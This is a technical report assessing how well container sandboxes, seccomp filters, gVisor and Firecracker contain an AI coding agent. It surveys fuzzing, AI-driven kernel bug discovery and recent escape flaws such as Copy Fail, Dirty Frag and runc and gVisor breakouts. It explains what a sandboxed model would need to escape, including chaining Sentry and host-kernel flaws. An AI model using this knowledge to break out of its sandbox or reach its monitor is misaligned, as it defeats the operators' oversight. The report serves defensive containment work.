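Some kernel developers think the bigger problem is that syzbot produces too many reports that don't matter. Theodore Tso (2026), in *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, wrote that the vast majority of the reports he sees require root privileges or a maliciously corrupted file system, and that nobody who funds his work cares about such cases. An ordinary program in a container usually can't trigger these bugs. A model with root in a microVM could trigger many of them, but it would crash only its own guest kernel. They matter most for containers that give the model real privileges on the host, so Tso's priorities fit most servers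 better than they fit a carelessly configured agent sandbox.

### Fuzzing hypervisors and their devices

Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues (2021), in *Nyx*, describe the code that emulates a guest's devices as typically the largest attack surface of a hypervisor.

Hypervisors are hard to fuzz because their virtual devices keep state from one test to the next. One test may switch a device off, and every later test of that device then does nothing. A crash may also depend on an input from thousands of tests earlier, which makes it hard to reproduce.

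Earlier tools each solved part of the problem. VDF took individual devices out of QEMU and fuzzed them as ordinary programs, with coverage guidance. This took a lot of manual work, and a device can behave differently outside its hypervisor. Hyper-Cube tested complete hypervisors but fuzzed them without coverage guidance. It still did better than VDF on nearly all benchmarks because it ran many more tests.

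Nyx applies coverage-guided fuzzing to complete hypervisors. It runs the hypervisor under test inside a second hypervisor, which saves the state of the whole machine and restores it thousands of times per second, so each test starts from the same point. On simple devices, Nyx took only a few minutes longer than Hyper-Cube to reach the same coverage, and on complex ones it did much better. The researchers found 44 new bugs and had requested 22 CVEs by publication.

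The 44 bugs Nyx found were in hypervisors that the best earlier fuzzers had already tested. An operator could have inferred little from a clean Hyper-Cube result about what Nyx would find. Nyx also has limits, since on complex devices it works best when someone has written a detailed description of how they behave.

### How gVisor's and Firecracker's developers check their code

Syzbot fuzzes gVisor as well as Linux. An undated snapshot of syzbot's gVisor page lists 315 reports that users or the system had closed without a fix. Many are failures of the test setup, and others are panics, in which the Sentry detects an internal error and shuts down. A panic ends the sandbox but doesn't let the model out. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* ranks escapes as most severe, above faults that stay within the sandbox.

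*G-Fuzz* (2024) presents a directed fuzzer built specifically for gVisor. A directed fuzzer steers its inputs toward a chosen piece of code instead of spreading them across the program. Companies that run their own versions of gVisor can use it to test the relevant code when someone reports a new flaw in the original.

Firecracker's developers use fuzzing too, but they also use Kani, a model checker for Rust, the language they use, that can rule some errors out. A fuzzer tries one input at a time, whereas Kani treats the input as an unknown and checks mathematically whether any value, within set size limits, could violate a stated property. Kani (2022) describes an early example in which the project's engineers tested Firecracker's virtual disk against one rule of virtio, the standard for how guests and virtual devices communicate. They checked that the disk follows the rule even when the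 guest sends malicious requests.

Over seven months, one Amazon scientist and one Firecracker engineer wrote checks for the virtio code and for the component that limits how fast a guest can use its devices. By August 2023, Firecracker's team was running 27 of these checks on every code change, in about 15 minutes, according to Kani (2023). AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reports that the checks exposed problems in both components, which the engineers fixed. Firecracker's developers had already invested in fuzzing, so the checks evidently added something beyond it. But they prove only selected properties of two components, and they don't cover KVM, which is C code in the host kernel.

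Amazon has gone further with a different hypervisor, Nitro, which runs its main cloud service. AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls which memory each virtual machine can use, and that engineers designed from the start for mathematical proof. In 2026 Amazon made it available on all machines with its Graviton5 processor. Nobody has proved anything comparable about the whole Linux kernel, in large part because the kernel is so big.

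### What fuzzing misses

A fuzzer detects a failure only if something crashes or a check reports an error. Suppose the kernel fails to check permissions and lets a program read another user's file. No memory error occurs and the kernel keeps running normally, so the fuzzer treats the read as a success. Detecting the flaw would require a rule specifying who may read the file. Developers can write and test such rules, but they have to think of each one first.

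Flaws that need a long sequence of system calls are also hard to find because there are so many possible sequences. If a flaw needs five particular calls in the right order, and the kernel offers 350, there are more than five trillion sequences, even before choosing arguments. Coverage guidance solves this when each correct step runs new code. It helps much less when the steps rerun the same code and change only the data in memory, because the fuzzer detects no new coverage and may discard the input. Some flaws are hard to find because they appear only when two processors act in a certain order. Nogikh notes that syzbot's tests of proposed changes miss bugs they can't reproduce.

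Fuzzers also leave some code unreached. Nogikh and Wang write that traditional fuzzing struggles with deeply nested code even when it has exact descriptions of the kernel's interfaces. After years of testing, syzbot had covered only 12 percent of the kernel's USB code. They had a language model read the source and write starting inputs for places that syzbot rarely or never reached. Coverage of the USB code rose to 19 percent, and the new inputs helped find more than 150 reproducible bugs across the kernel. In a separate test on 500 randomly chosen locations that syzbot had never reached, the method reached about 16 percent.

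### Models reading code that fuzzers had tested

In 2026, models that read the kernel's source code directly found far more bugs. Tan (2026), in *VEGA*, a proposal to kernel developers, reports that a code-auditing tool of that name had found hundreds of valid kernel bugs since February. His team prioritized bugs that a program can trigger without root, and worked on fixes for more than 100 of them. Tso's objection to syzbot's reports does not apply to such bugs.

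Individual cases fit the same pattern. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a flaw in the kernel's network file sharing that let an attacker read sensitive kernel memory over the network. Syzbot had been running for about the last nine of those 23 years. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that appears only when a video frame has one specific, very unusual number of parts. Random changes to a video file would almost never produce that number, but a reader of the code can work it out.

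The most relevant finding for sandboxes concerns a virtual machine monitor in commercial use. Its developers wrote it in a memory-safe language, which prevents most memory errors. Mythos Preview still found a flaw that let a guest corrupt memory on the host, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. Memory corruption is only a step toward an escape, although VentureBeat calls this flaw an escape. The flaw shows that a small, carefully built interface can have a serious error that its developers' testing missed.

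Fuzzing is still useful because a fuzzer's report comes with a crash that actually happened, while a model's report may be wrong. *From Findings to Fixes* (Tan, 2026), which draws on the triage of more than 1,000 kernel bugs, lists false positives, duplicates and failures that nobody can reproduce among the problems with AI findings. The quality of these findings has improved, however. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports on the kernel's security list, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that most are now correct.

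Every day, Tarreau also sees different people report the same bug, which he says never happened before. This is more likely because people are using similar models, which find the same bugs, than because the flaws are running out, since OpenAI's October run found far more flaws than its July run.

### What a clean record is worth

If a program passes *n* independent random tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of such inputs make it fail. After a billion clean tests, that is three in a billion. But this bound applies to random inputs, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If a flaw needs one particular eight-byte value, about one random input in 18 quintillion will trigger it. A billion random tests would have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding it, while a model that reads the code might need one attempt.

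A clean fuzzing record is still moderately good evidence for a small interface. A fuzzer can run most of the code and put a simple device into most of its states, so it has probably found the errors that are easy to trigger. Developers can also prove the most important properties, as Firecracker's developers have begun to do. Before relying on the record, an operator should ask how much of the code the fuzzer reached and whether a newer fuzzer has since found anything.

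Fuzzing has found bugs in large interfaces such as the full Linux system-call interface, and where it has found few or none, the fuzzer may just be unable to reach the code. If syzbot had reported no USB bugs before 2026, we still wouldn't have known whether there were bugs in the 88 percent of the USB code it had not run.

A failed search by a capable model would be stronger evidence than either kind of fuzzing record, and its price depends directly on the size of the interface. OpenAI spent $1.2 million to examine 2.8 million lines of the kernel, or about 43 cents per line. At that rate, searching the whole kernel would cost about $17 million. Searching all of a 50,000-line monitor would cost about $21,000, which an operator could afford to repeat for every new model.

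## How far does seccomp filtering reduce the risk?

The easiest way to reduce the amount of kernel code a model can attack is to block some of its system calls. Seccomp does this without replacing the kernel or adding a virtual machine, and Docker, the most widely used container software, applies a seccomp filter by default. How much this helps depends on which calls the model can do without and how much kernel code the remaining calls can reach.

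### How a filter works

A seccomp filter is a small program written in BPF, a restricted language that Linux first used for sorting network packets. Once a process installs the filter, the kernel runs it before acting on any system call from that process. Container software installs the filter just before it starts the model's code.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a seccomp filter receives a system call's number, its argument values and some other information, such as the processor type. Based on the filter's return value, the kernel runs the call, logs and runs it, refuses it with an error, or kills the process. A filter can also pass the call to a supervising program, which somewhat resembles system-call interposition.

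The model can't escape the filter by starting another program. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*, child processes inherit their parent's filters, and the filters stay in place when a process loads a new program. A process may be able to add filters, but the kernel always applies the strictest result, so added filters can only tighten the rules.

### What a filter cannot read

Some system call arguments are plain numbers, such as how many bytes to read. Others are pointers, which give the address of data in the program's memory. A request to open a file contains the address of the file's name, and a seccomp filter can't follow that address to read the name. The filter can therefore stop a program from opening any files, but it can't block a password file while allowing the program's own source code. Other parts of the kernel have to make that distinction.

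The kernel's developers chose this limit deliberately. If a filter read the file name from memory, another thread of the same program could change the name after the check but before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation describes such attacks as common in interposition systems, and seccomp avoids them by checking only plain values. The documentation also states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and presents seccomp as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

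A single system call can also reach a lot of kernel code. *ioctl* sends commands to device drivers, and each driver defines its own commands. *socket* opens a communication channel and takes the protocol as an argument, and each protocol has its own kernel code. If an operator allows such a call with any arguments, all of that code stays reachable unless another check prevents it.

Both limits caused trouble for Docker in the spring of 2026. Copy Fail, the flaw that gave ordinary users root on most Linux systems, was in the kernel's cryptography code, which programs reach by opening a special type of socket. Docker (2026) reports that its default filter allowed this type, so code in an ordinary container could exploit the flaw. Docker's first fix made the filter refuse the type, which is passed as a plain number. However, an older system call puts the same number in memory and passes a pointer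 to it. The filter couldn't tell which of these requests were dangerous, so Docker blocked the older call completely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs.

Changes to the filter could not have solved this problem. Docker's next version restored the older call and moved the check to AppArmor and SELinux, two access-control systems built into the kernel. They act when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call requested it. On a host that uses neither system, only a kernel fix fully removes the problem. Docker's documentation of the default filter still lists the older call as blocked, so an operator should check the installed version instead of relying on the documentation.

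### What Docker's default filter removes

The same documentation describes the default filter as "moderately protective" and says it blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls, or roughly one in seven.

Even this overstates the reduction for an ordinary container. The documentation explains why 55 significant calls are blocked, some only in part. About 35 of these, including the ones that load code into the kernel or set its clock, also require a privilege that Docker normally withholds from containers. Several others are obsolete. Most of the filter's rules therefore forbid things the model could not have done anyway, though the filter is a useful backup if an operator grants a container too many privileges.

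A few of the rules matter much more than the others. Docker blocks the three io_uring calls because attackers can use flaws in io_uring to break out of containers, as Google's bounty hunters often did. The filter also stops a container from creating new namespaces, including user namespaces, whose privileges can open kernel code that is normally available only to root. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* shows that a command to create a namespace fails in a standard Docker container but succeeds when the filter is off.

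### Filters fitted to one program

A filter can be much tighter if the operator knows what the container will run. *Confine* (Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that writes such filters automatically. It starts a container and records which programs run in the first 30 seconds. It then analyzes those programs and their libraries, without running them, to find every system call they might make. The filter blocks all other calls.

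Confine analyzes a program's code because observing the program as it runs misses rare behavior. Nginx, a web server, deletes old files from its cache only when the cache is full. A tool that watched Nginx briefly would see no deletions, and the resulting filter would break the server weeks later. Confine found that Nginx needs 160 system calls, while an earlier project that relied on observation found only 76.

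Confine's filters worked for 146 of 150 public container images, the packaged file systems from which containers start. They blocked between 100 and 219 of the kernel's 326 system calls, depending on the image, and at least 145 for about half the images. Docker's default filter at the time blocked 49. Across all the images, Confine's filters neutralized 51 known kernel CVEs in addition to the 25 that Docker's filter already covered.

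The paper gives no figure for the share of all past kernel flaws that these 51 CVEs represent. The count includes any CVE that a filter neutralized in at least one image, and 26 of the 51 were behind *ioctl*, which Confine could block in only one image. Blocking three times as many calls as Docker did added an average of about 13 CVEs per container to the 25 already covered, an increase of about half. Many of these additional CVEs would only let an attacker crash the kernel or read some of its memory.

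The group's second approach tightens the filter after the server has started. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues observed in *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* (2020) that a server needs many calls only during startup, when it reads its settings, opens network ports and launches helper processes. An expert marks the point in the code where the server moves on to answering requests. The tool works out which calls the server can still need after that point, and the server installs a stricter filter when it gets there.

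The researchers tested this on six popular servers. After startup, the servers could still make between 76 and 97 of 333 system calls, compared with 90 to 127 under a single filter for the whole run. The post-startup filters neutralized 53 kernel CVEs in at least one server, including 40 that the whole-run filters also neutralized. This result is also a count, and the researchers don't give the share of all kernel CVEs it represents.

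The stricter filters covered 13 CVEs that the other filters missed in some or all of the servers. For 11 of them, this depended on blocking *execve*, the call that starts a new program. A web server can often run without that call once it has started, but a coding agent uses it whenever it runs a command.

### Why coding agents are hard to filter tightly

Both methods require knowing in advance which programs will run. A coding agent may install a package, compile it, start a database to test it, and then run a program it has just created. Confine analyzes only the programs that start during its 30-second recording and any others the operator lists. It blocked 184 system calls for the plain Ubuntu image, more than for Nginx, presumably because the Ubuntu image starts little more than a shell. If an agent installed a normal set of development tools on that image with this filter in place,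 some of them wouldn't work.

Development tools also need different system calls, and the filter has to allow every call that any of them needs. Build systems start large numbers of processes, package managers change the ownership and permissions of files, debuggers inspect other running programs, and test suites open network ports and share memory between processes. A web browser used for testing may try to create namespaces for its own sandbox. By Confine's count, MySQL needs up to 191 calls and PostgreSQL up to 193, not including any further calls needed by a compiler or by code the model writes.

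If a filter is too strict, programs fail with confusing errors, and whoever needs the work done will probably loosen it. Rossi, Beretta and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Temporally-Specialized System Call Filters*, note that precise filters often require significant changes to the application. An operator can't make those changes to every tool an agent might install. Marchand and colleagues observe that much open-source agent software uses standard Docker containers for performance and compatibility, and a custom filter would reduce that compatibility.

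Researchers are still trying to automate the work. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) generates container policies by observing programs as they run, taking the environment into account. But an agent's past actions are a poor guide to what it will need later, so the problem with Nginx's cache is likely to be worse for agents.

Operators could still filter tightly for narrow jobs. A container that only runs short Python calculations needs far fewer system calls than one that builds a web browser. An agent could use both for different tasks, which would reduce the time it spends with access to a broad set of calls. This wouldn't help much if most of the agent's work were general software development.

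### How containers have failed

A container can fail because of a flaw in the kernel or in the program that sets up the container. On Linux that program is usually runc, which Docker, Podman and Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines) use by default. It runs on the host with high privileges and does much of its work before the container's seccomp filter takes effect, so the filter offers little protection against flaws in runc.

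CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes three flaws that let an attacker bypass runc's limits on writing to sensitive system files. The attacker had to influence how a container started, for example through the Dockerfile used to build its image. These flaws therefore matter most to operators who build containers from files the model has written. eSecurity Planet's *Dangerous runC Flaws Could Allow Hackers to Escape Docker Containers* lists the fixed runc versions as 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3.

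The pattern behind the kernel flaws of spring 2026 goes back at least to 2022. Edera's *Dirty Frag* groups Dirty Pipe, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag together because each makes the kernel write to shared memory as if nothing else were using it. That memory is part of the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of files so that every program on the machine can read them quickly. An attacker who changes a copy there can change what every other program reads without changing the file on disk.

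| Public since | Flaw | Component at fault | Fix | Did Docker's default filter stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Dirty COW | Kernel memory management | Kernel update | No, exploits could use permitted calls |
| October 2017 | CVE-2017-5123 | Kernel process management | Kernel update | No |
| February 2019 | CVE-2019-5736 | runc | runc update | No |
| March 2022 | Dirty Pipe | Kernel pipes and page cache | Kernel update | No |
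| January 2024 | CVE-2024-21626 | runc | runc 1.1.12 | No |
| November 2025 | Three runc flaws | runc | Three patched versions | No, runc acts before the filter applies |
| April 2026 | Copy Fail | Kernel cryptography | Kernel update | No, until Docker changed its defaults |
| May 2026 | Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284) | Kernel networking (IPsec) | Kernel update | Probably, since it needs a user namespace |
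| May 2026 | Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43500) | Kernel networking (RxRPC) | None when it became public | Probably not |
| May 2026 | Fragnesia | Kernel networking (IPsec) | Kernel update | Probably, since it needs a user namespace |
| May 2026 | DirtyDecrypt | Kernel networking (RxRPC) | Kernel update | Unclear |

The default filter probably stopped two of these flaws, both by blocking new namespaces. The table understates the benefit of filtering because flaws become famous when their exploits work in common settings. Few people remember the 25 CVEs that Ghavamnia and colleagues found Docker's filter had neutralized, and nobody has counted the io_uring exploits that failed because a container couldn't make the necessary calls.

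A tighter filter would have stopped more of them on some machines. Ghavamnia and colleagues cite CVE-2017-5123 as a flaw that attackers could use to escape a container, and Confine blocked the vulnerable system call in 114 images. Dirty Pipe and Dirty Frag depend on a family of calls that move file data without copying it. Confine blocked the best-known of these, *splice*, in 57 images, which would at least have made exploitation harder there.

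In each case, the outcome depended on whether the container's programs needed the system call that exposed the flaw. An operator can't plan around this because nobody knows where the next flaw will be. A database that needs 190 calls has a fair chance of avoiding any given flaw, but an agent that needs most of the list has a much smaller chance.

### Red Hat's test with SELinux

SELinux labels every process and file and checks each access against a policy that applies even to root. Its checks run deeper in the kernel than seccomp's, after the kernel has identified the file or object being requested. That is why Docker turned to SELinux when the seccomp filter could not read the data a pointer referred to.

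Sean Rickerd tested the Fragnesia exploit for Red Hat on an unpatched kernel. In a standard container, the exploit failed because it couldn't create a user namespace. It failed at the same point in a container running as root, which is common for older applications. When Rickerd gave a container extensive privileges and turned seccomp off, the exploit could create the namespace, but SELinux blocked a later step in setting it up, so the exploit never reached the flawed code.

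The container without seccomp provides the clearest evidence that SELinux stopped the exploit, because the filter can't have contributed to that result. It's less clear what stopped it in the other two. Rickerd credits SELinux and OpenShift's default restrictions, but namespace creation worked only after he had both removed the filter and raised the privileges, so seccomp may have been blocking it before. Testing a container with seccomp on and SELinux off would have helped to separate their effects, but he didn't report such a test.

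Fragnesia was also fairly easy to contain because its exploit, unlike Copy Fail's, needed a user namespace. In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), Rickerd describes an earlier test in which he used Copy Fail to become root inside an OpenShift container within seconds. He then tried several ways to reach the host from there, and all failed. He warned that the result could differ if an administrator had started the container with looser settings.

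In that test, becoming root in the container did not give Rickerd control of the host, but Copy Fail's effects may still have spread outside the container. According to Docker, the flaw's changes to the page cache are visible to the host and to any other container that uses the same file. Writing to a file that another container reads is already an escape, even if the attacker never gets a command line on the host. Rickerd didn't report whether his changes reached other containers.

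SELinux can block Copy Fail, but Docker had to add a rule for it after researchers published the flaw. The existing policy was enough to block Fragnesia. Access control of this kind is therefore most useful when an exploit needs to do something no normal container should, such as setting up a privileged namespace, and less useful when the exploit begins with something nobody had seen a reason to forbid.

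### When filtering was active and did not help

Copy Fail is the best-documented case, because the company that maintains the filter has itself described the failure. Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Copy Fail' (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) reports confirmed exploitation and says the flaw has been on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities since May 1.

The evidence on Dirty Frag is weaker because it comes largely from companies that sell microVM sandboxes. Edera reports that a container with default seccomp settings on Amazon's Kubernetes service can reach both Dirty Frag flaws, and that CVE-2026-43500 does not need a user namespace. The rule that probably stopped Fragnesia would therefore not stop CVE-2026-43500. But "default" is ambiguous. Kubernetes has long started containers with no seccomp filter unless the operator asks for one, so Edera's result may not apply to Docker's filter.

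A forum post by ShivamNayak11 in *Dirty Frag* reports a direct test from a company that runs AI agents in Firecracker. An ordinary user in a Docker container with seccomp enabled became root in less than two seconds. The test used CVE-2026-43284, which Edera says requires a user namespace, but Docker's default filter blocks containers from creating one. The tester may have used a different filter or another setting that the post doesn't mention.

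The post also doesn't clearly show an escape from the container. After becoming root, the tester read a password file, the kernel's startup settings and some of Docker's storage paths. A container has its own password file, and a program inside it can normally read the other two without an exploit. The result is good evidence that a program can become root despite an active filter, but it adds little to what Copy Fail had already shown about reaching the host.

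Filtering is more useful once people know about a flaw, because a filter update can considerably shorten the time that hosts are exposed. An operator can apply the update by installing a new version of Docker and restarting it, without restarting the host. For several days, this was the only protection many Docker users had against Copy Fail.

A model that finds a previously unknown kernel flaw has to get past only the filter already in place. The vulnerable code behind Copy Fail had been reachable through Docker's default filter since about 2017, and nobody had reason to block it before the flaw was discovered. Against such a model, the default filter helps mainly if the flaw is in io_uring or exploiting it requires creating a new namespace. A filter written for a single program blocks access to more of the kernel, but a general-purpose coding agent can rarely work behind one.

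## How far does system-call interposition reduce the risk?

System-call interposition lets a separate program read everything about a call, including the file names that a seccomp filter can't read. Early tools used this access to check calls. Most of gVisor's security advantage comes from handling the calls itself instead.

### Checking calls and passing them on

System-call interposition dates from the 1990s. The motivating problem, according to MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025), was that web browsers opened downloaded documents in a viewer called Ghostscript, and the format let these documents read and write the user's files and start programs. In 1996, researchers presented a tool called Janus to confine such viewers.

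The later version of Janus used a small module in the Linux kernel to pause the viewer at each sensitive system call and notify a separate checking program. The checker compared the call with a policy, such as a list of files the viewer could open. The kernel then ran the viewer's original call or returned an error. Systrace, another tool of the period, had a very similar design.

Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes what went wrong over several versions of Janus. Many of the problems arose because the checker and the kernel interpreted calls separately, so the kernel could do something other than what the checker had approved. This could happen because the checker's records were out of date, because it interpreted a file name differently, or because the program changed something after the check but before the kernel acted.

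These errors were hard to see. For example, Janus kept its own record of a program's network connections, and the record could become wrong. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code and several other people looked it over, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later.

Refusing calls could also be dangerous. Garfinkel found common server programs that asked to give up root privileges and never checked whether the request had succeeded. A sandbox that refused the request would have left them running as root.

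Janus solved part of the timing problem by copying a call's arguments into kernel memory before checking them. The code for this made up about a quarter of its kernel module. But Janus did not support multithreaded programs, and Garfinkel knew of no similar tool that did. Compilers, browsers and test suites routinely use threads, so a coding agent could do little under a tool with this limit. Researchers are still working on interposition's weaknesses. For example, *Clair Obscur*, by Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, presents a system called K23.

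### Answering calls instead

Garfinkel advised designers to avoid duplicating the operating system's functions, but gVisor duplicates most of them. Its user-space kernel, the Sentry, has its own process management, memory management, file systems and network stack.

When the Sentry handles a call differently from Linux, the result is usually a compatibility bug rather than a security hole. The program gets a wrong answer, but the host kernel never receives the original call. Janus passed approved calls on to the kernel, so if it misinterpreted one, the kernel could do something the check was not meant to allow.

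When a program in gVisor makes a system call, a component called the platform stops the program and passes the call to the Sentry. The Sentry handles the call using its own records or, if it needs the host, makes a system call of its own. Systrap, the default platform since 2023, uses seccomp to catch calls instead of filtering them, and another platform uses KVM.

A separate process, the Gofer, manages access to the container's files. It normally opens a file and gives the Sentry a handle for reading and writing it. In a stricter setup, the Gofer also does the reading and writing. Garfinkel had suggested a similar design, in which a trusted proxy accesses files on the program's behalf.

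The Sentry's developers wrote it in Go, a memory-safe language. Go prevents a program from going outside the bounds of its data or reusing memory it has released, which are two of the most common kinds of kernel flaw. The developers keep the few pieces of code that bypass these protections in specially named files so that reviewers can find them, and they don't allow C code in the Sentry.

Like any kernel, the Sentry allocates memory to the programs it runs, and Go's protection doesn't ensure that each program gets the right memory. In 2018 the Sentry miscounted references to some shared memory. According to OSV's *CVE-2018-19333* (2018), an attacker could use the error to overwrite the memory of root processes inside the sandbox, but not to escape it.

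A strict seccomp filter surrounds the Sentry in case an attacker takes it over. If the Sentry makes a call that the filter doesn't allow, the host kernel kills the sandbox. The Sentry also runs with few privileges and an empty view of the host's file system. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains that the developers design this second layer on the assumption that an attacker will break the first.

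Writing a system-call filter for the Sentry is much easier than writing one for a coding agent, because the Sentry is a single program whose developers know which calls it makes. The agent can install a compiler or start a database without any change to the Sentry's filter.

### How many calls are on each side

In 2019, gVisor's Sentry implemented 237 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls. gVisor's current compatibility table lists 274 of 350 as fully or partly implemented on Intel and AMD processors, and 250 of 294 on the ARM processors that some cloud servers use. Some of the partly implemented calls are accepted but do little or nothing.

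gVisor's limits of 53 host system calls, or 68 with networking, match a 2019 count by its developers. An outside researcher's log in *Gvisor inside* (2018) shows a filter that permits 55 calls, which roughly confirms the lower figure.

No single count of host calls fits every gVisor installation. Perot (2024), in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, explains that gVisor builds the filter when the sandbox starts, and that its contents depend on the platform and on optional features such as host networking and graphics processor support. People still quote the 2019 number, including Modal, which sells gVisor sandboxes and gives roughly 68 host calls in *run untrusted code safely*. In 2019, gVisor's developers also stressed that the Sentry couldn't open files, but their current security documentation makes an exception for an option called directfs. To know the attack surface, an operator should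 check the filter that their own configuration produces.

Each system call that developers add to the Sentry gives the model more code to attack in the first layer, which makes the Sentry easier to break. The exposed part of the second layer, the host kernel, grows only if the new feature needs a host call that the Sentry doesn't already make. gVisor can therefore become more compatible with Linux without exposing more of the host kernel.

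### What an escape takes

For most attacks, the model first has to find a flaw that lets it control the Sentry. It could then make any host call the filter allows, with arguments it chooses. To get further, it would need a second flaw, either in the host kernel code that handles those calls or in the filter. gVisor's developers point out that the Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both.

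Control of the Sentry is already valuable to an attacker, because the Sentry holds the handles to every file and network connection the sandbox may use. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and all the containers in a pod share one Sentry. A flaw in the Sentry could let an agent reach the other containers in its pod, so an operator shouldn't put the agent's monitor or passwords there. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) demonstrates a safer arrangement, in which three AI agents each run in their own sandbox, and the models and chat server they use run in other sandboxes.

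Some attacks need only one flaw. The model's code runs directly on the processor, and the host kernel has to respond to certain processor events even when the code makes no system call. gVisor's documentation cites an earlier flaw, POPSS, that an attacker could exploit just by running ordinary code, and says gVisor relies on the host to defend against such attacks. A single flaw in the Gofer or in the software that starts the sandbox could also be enough, since both run outside the Sentry.

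### gVisor's public record

The best-known flaws in gVisor itself come from its first year.

| Public since | Flaw | Component at fault | Effect | Did it cross the sandbox boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | CVE-2018-16359 | The Sentry's seccomp filter | Renaming files on the host | Yes, for an attacker able to make the Sentry's host calls |
| October 2018 | Horn's file flaw | File handling between the Sentry and its helper | Overwriting files on the host | Yes |
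| November 2018 | CVE-2018-19333 | The Sentry's handling of shared memory | Overwriting memory of root processes in the sandbox | No |
| May 2024 | CVE-2023-7258 | Reference counting | Crashing the sandbox | No |
| March 2025 | CVE-2025-2713 | runsc, the program that runs gVisor | Privilege escalation through file access | Unclear |

gVisor's developers fixed at least the first four. The filter flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2018-16359* (2018) describes, shows that the second layer can fail too. The filter permitted a call for renaming files that it should have blocked. The 2024 flaw, in Akaoma's *CVE-2023-7258 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2024), is another error in counting the users of something, so Go had again not prevented a mistake of that kind. Akaoma's *CVE-2025-2713 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2025) describes the latest flaw as a local privilege escalation, which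 doesn't establish that sandboxed code could use it to get out.

Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, showed that an attacker could use the October 2018 flaw to get out of a gVisor container and overwrite files on the host, according to Vumetric's *Google Project Zero-es in on Google project* (2018). By the definition of escape used here, this contradicts the claim, often made by people who recommend gVisor, that nobody has published a full escape from it.

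Cybersecurity Help traces Horn's flaw to a race between the Sentry's record of the file tree, a second record in a helper process outside the sandbox, and the host's actual files. An attacker could make the three inconsistent. Garfinkel had described this problem 15 years earlier, and it recurred in a part of gVisor where two programs still had to keep matching records of the same files. The attack needed no second flaw in the host kernel, presumably because the helper worked outside the Sentry's filter.

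A narrower version of the claim may still be true. None of the five flaws involved an attacker taking over the Sentry and then using a flaw in the host kernel to run code there. gVisor's security policy uses "escape" only for running code on the host and classifies unauthorized writes to host files separately. By that definition, Horn's flaw was not an escape. The distinction hardly matters to an operator whose host files include the monitor's own program.

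### Host flaws that gVisor did and did not stop

gVisor's main purpose is to keep sandboxed programs away from flaws in the host kernel, and the best recent evidence that it does so is Fragnesia, one of the four kernel flaws of spring 2026. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported on May 14 that the flaw let an attacker break out of an ordinary container and become root on the host. Google's standard Kubernetes clusters were vulnerable if their machines ran Ubuntu. Clusters that used GKE Sandbox, Google's version of gVisor, were not.

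Kernel fixes had just appeared, and Google was still building them into its releases. GKE Sandbox users were already protected without an update, but Docker users had to wait several days after Copy Fail became public for an effective filter change. Google Cloud was still updating its Fragnesia entry on July 16.

gVisor's design should also have stopped Copy Fail, which depends on a host socket, because the Sentry can't open host sockets in its default configuration. This is an inference from the design, and a test on a vulnerable host would be better evidence.

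gVisor's protection depends on keeping its default settings. Some operators turn on host networking because it is faster, which exposes the host's network code to the sandbox. Under gVisor's security policy, an escape through a Linux network flaw in that setup counts as a Linux vulnerability and does not get a gVisor CVE.

gVisor did not stop a group of flaws in containerd, the program that many Kubernetes systems use to prepare and start containers. One of these 2026 flaws could let an attacker read any file on the host. Google Cloud says the group affected all configurations of its Kubernetes service that used its two standard Linux images, and explains that containerd does some of the vulnerable work on the host before it starts gVisor. Like the runc flaws of 2025, they were in code that acts before the sandbox's protection begins.

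### What a short record on a less-studied target proves

gVisor's five CVEs in eight years can't be compared directly with the Linux kernel's thousands a year, because the two projects assign CVEs by nearly opposite rules. The Linux project assigns one to almost any fix, whereas gVisor normally assigns one only to a flaw that crosses the sandbox boundary, is specific to gVisor, and doesn't depend on the attacker controlling the configuration.

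A flaw that gave an attacker control of the Sentry but went no further would normally get no CVE, even though the attacker would have broken through the first of two layers. An operator who wants to know how often that layer fails would therefore have to read gVisor's code changes and syzbot's reports.

Severity scores don't help much either. The 2018 shared-memory flaw has a score of 9.8 out of 10 in OSV, although according to the description in the same OSV entry, it doesn't let an attacker escape.

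Even a complete record would be weak evidence about rare events. Suppose researchers had searched gVisor with constant effort since 2018 and never found a way to chain a Sentry flaw with a host flaw. After eight years without a discovery, we could be 95 percent confident only that searching at that level of effort turns up such chains less often than about once every 2.7 years. A stronger searcher could find them more often.

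The effort spent looking for vulnerabilities has not been constant, and the October run by OpenAI's agents on the kernel showed how quickly a stronger search can find flaws in code with a reassuring record. A similar search of the Sentry might find very little, since Go prevents many of the errors that the agents exploited in C code, but we can't predict that from the Sentry's clean record.

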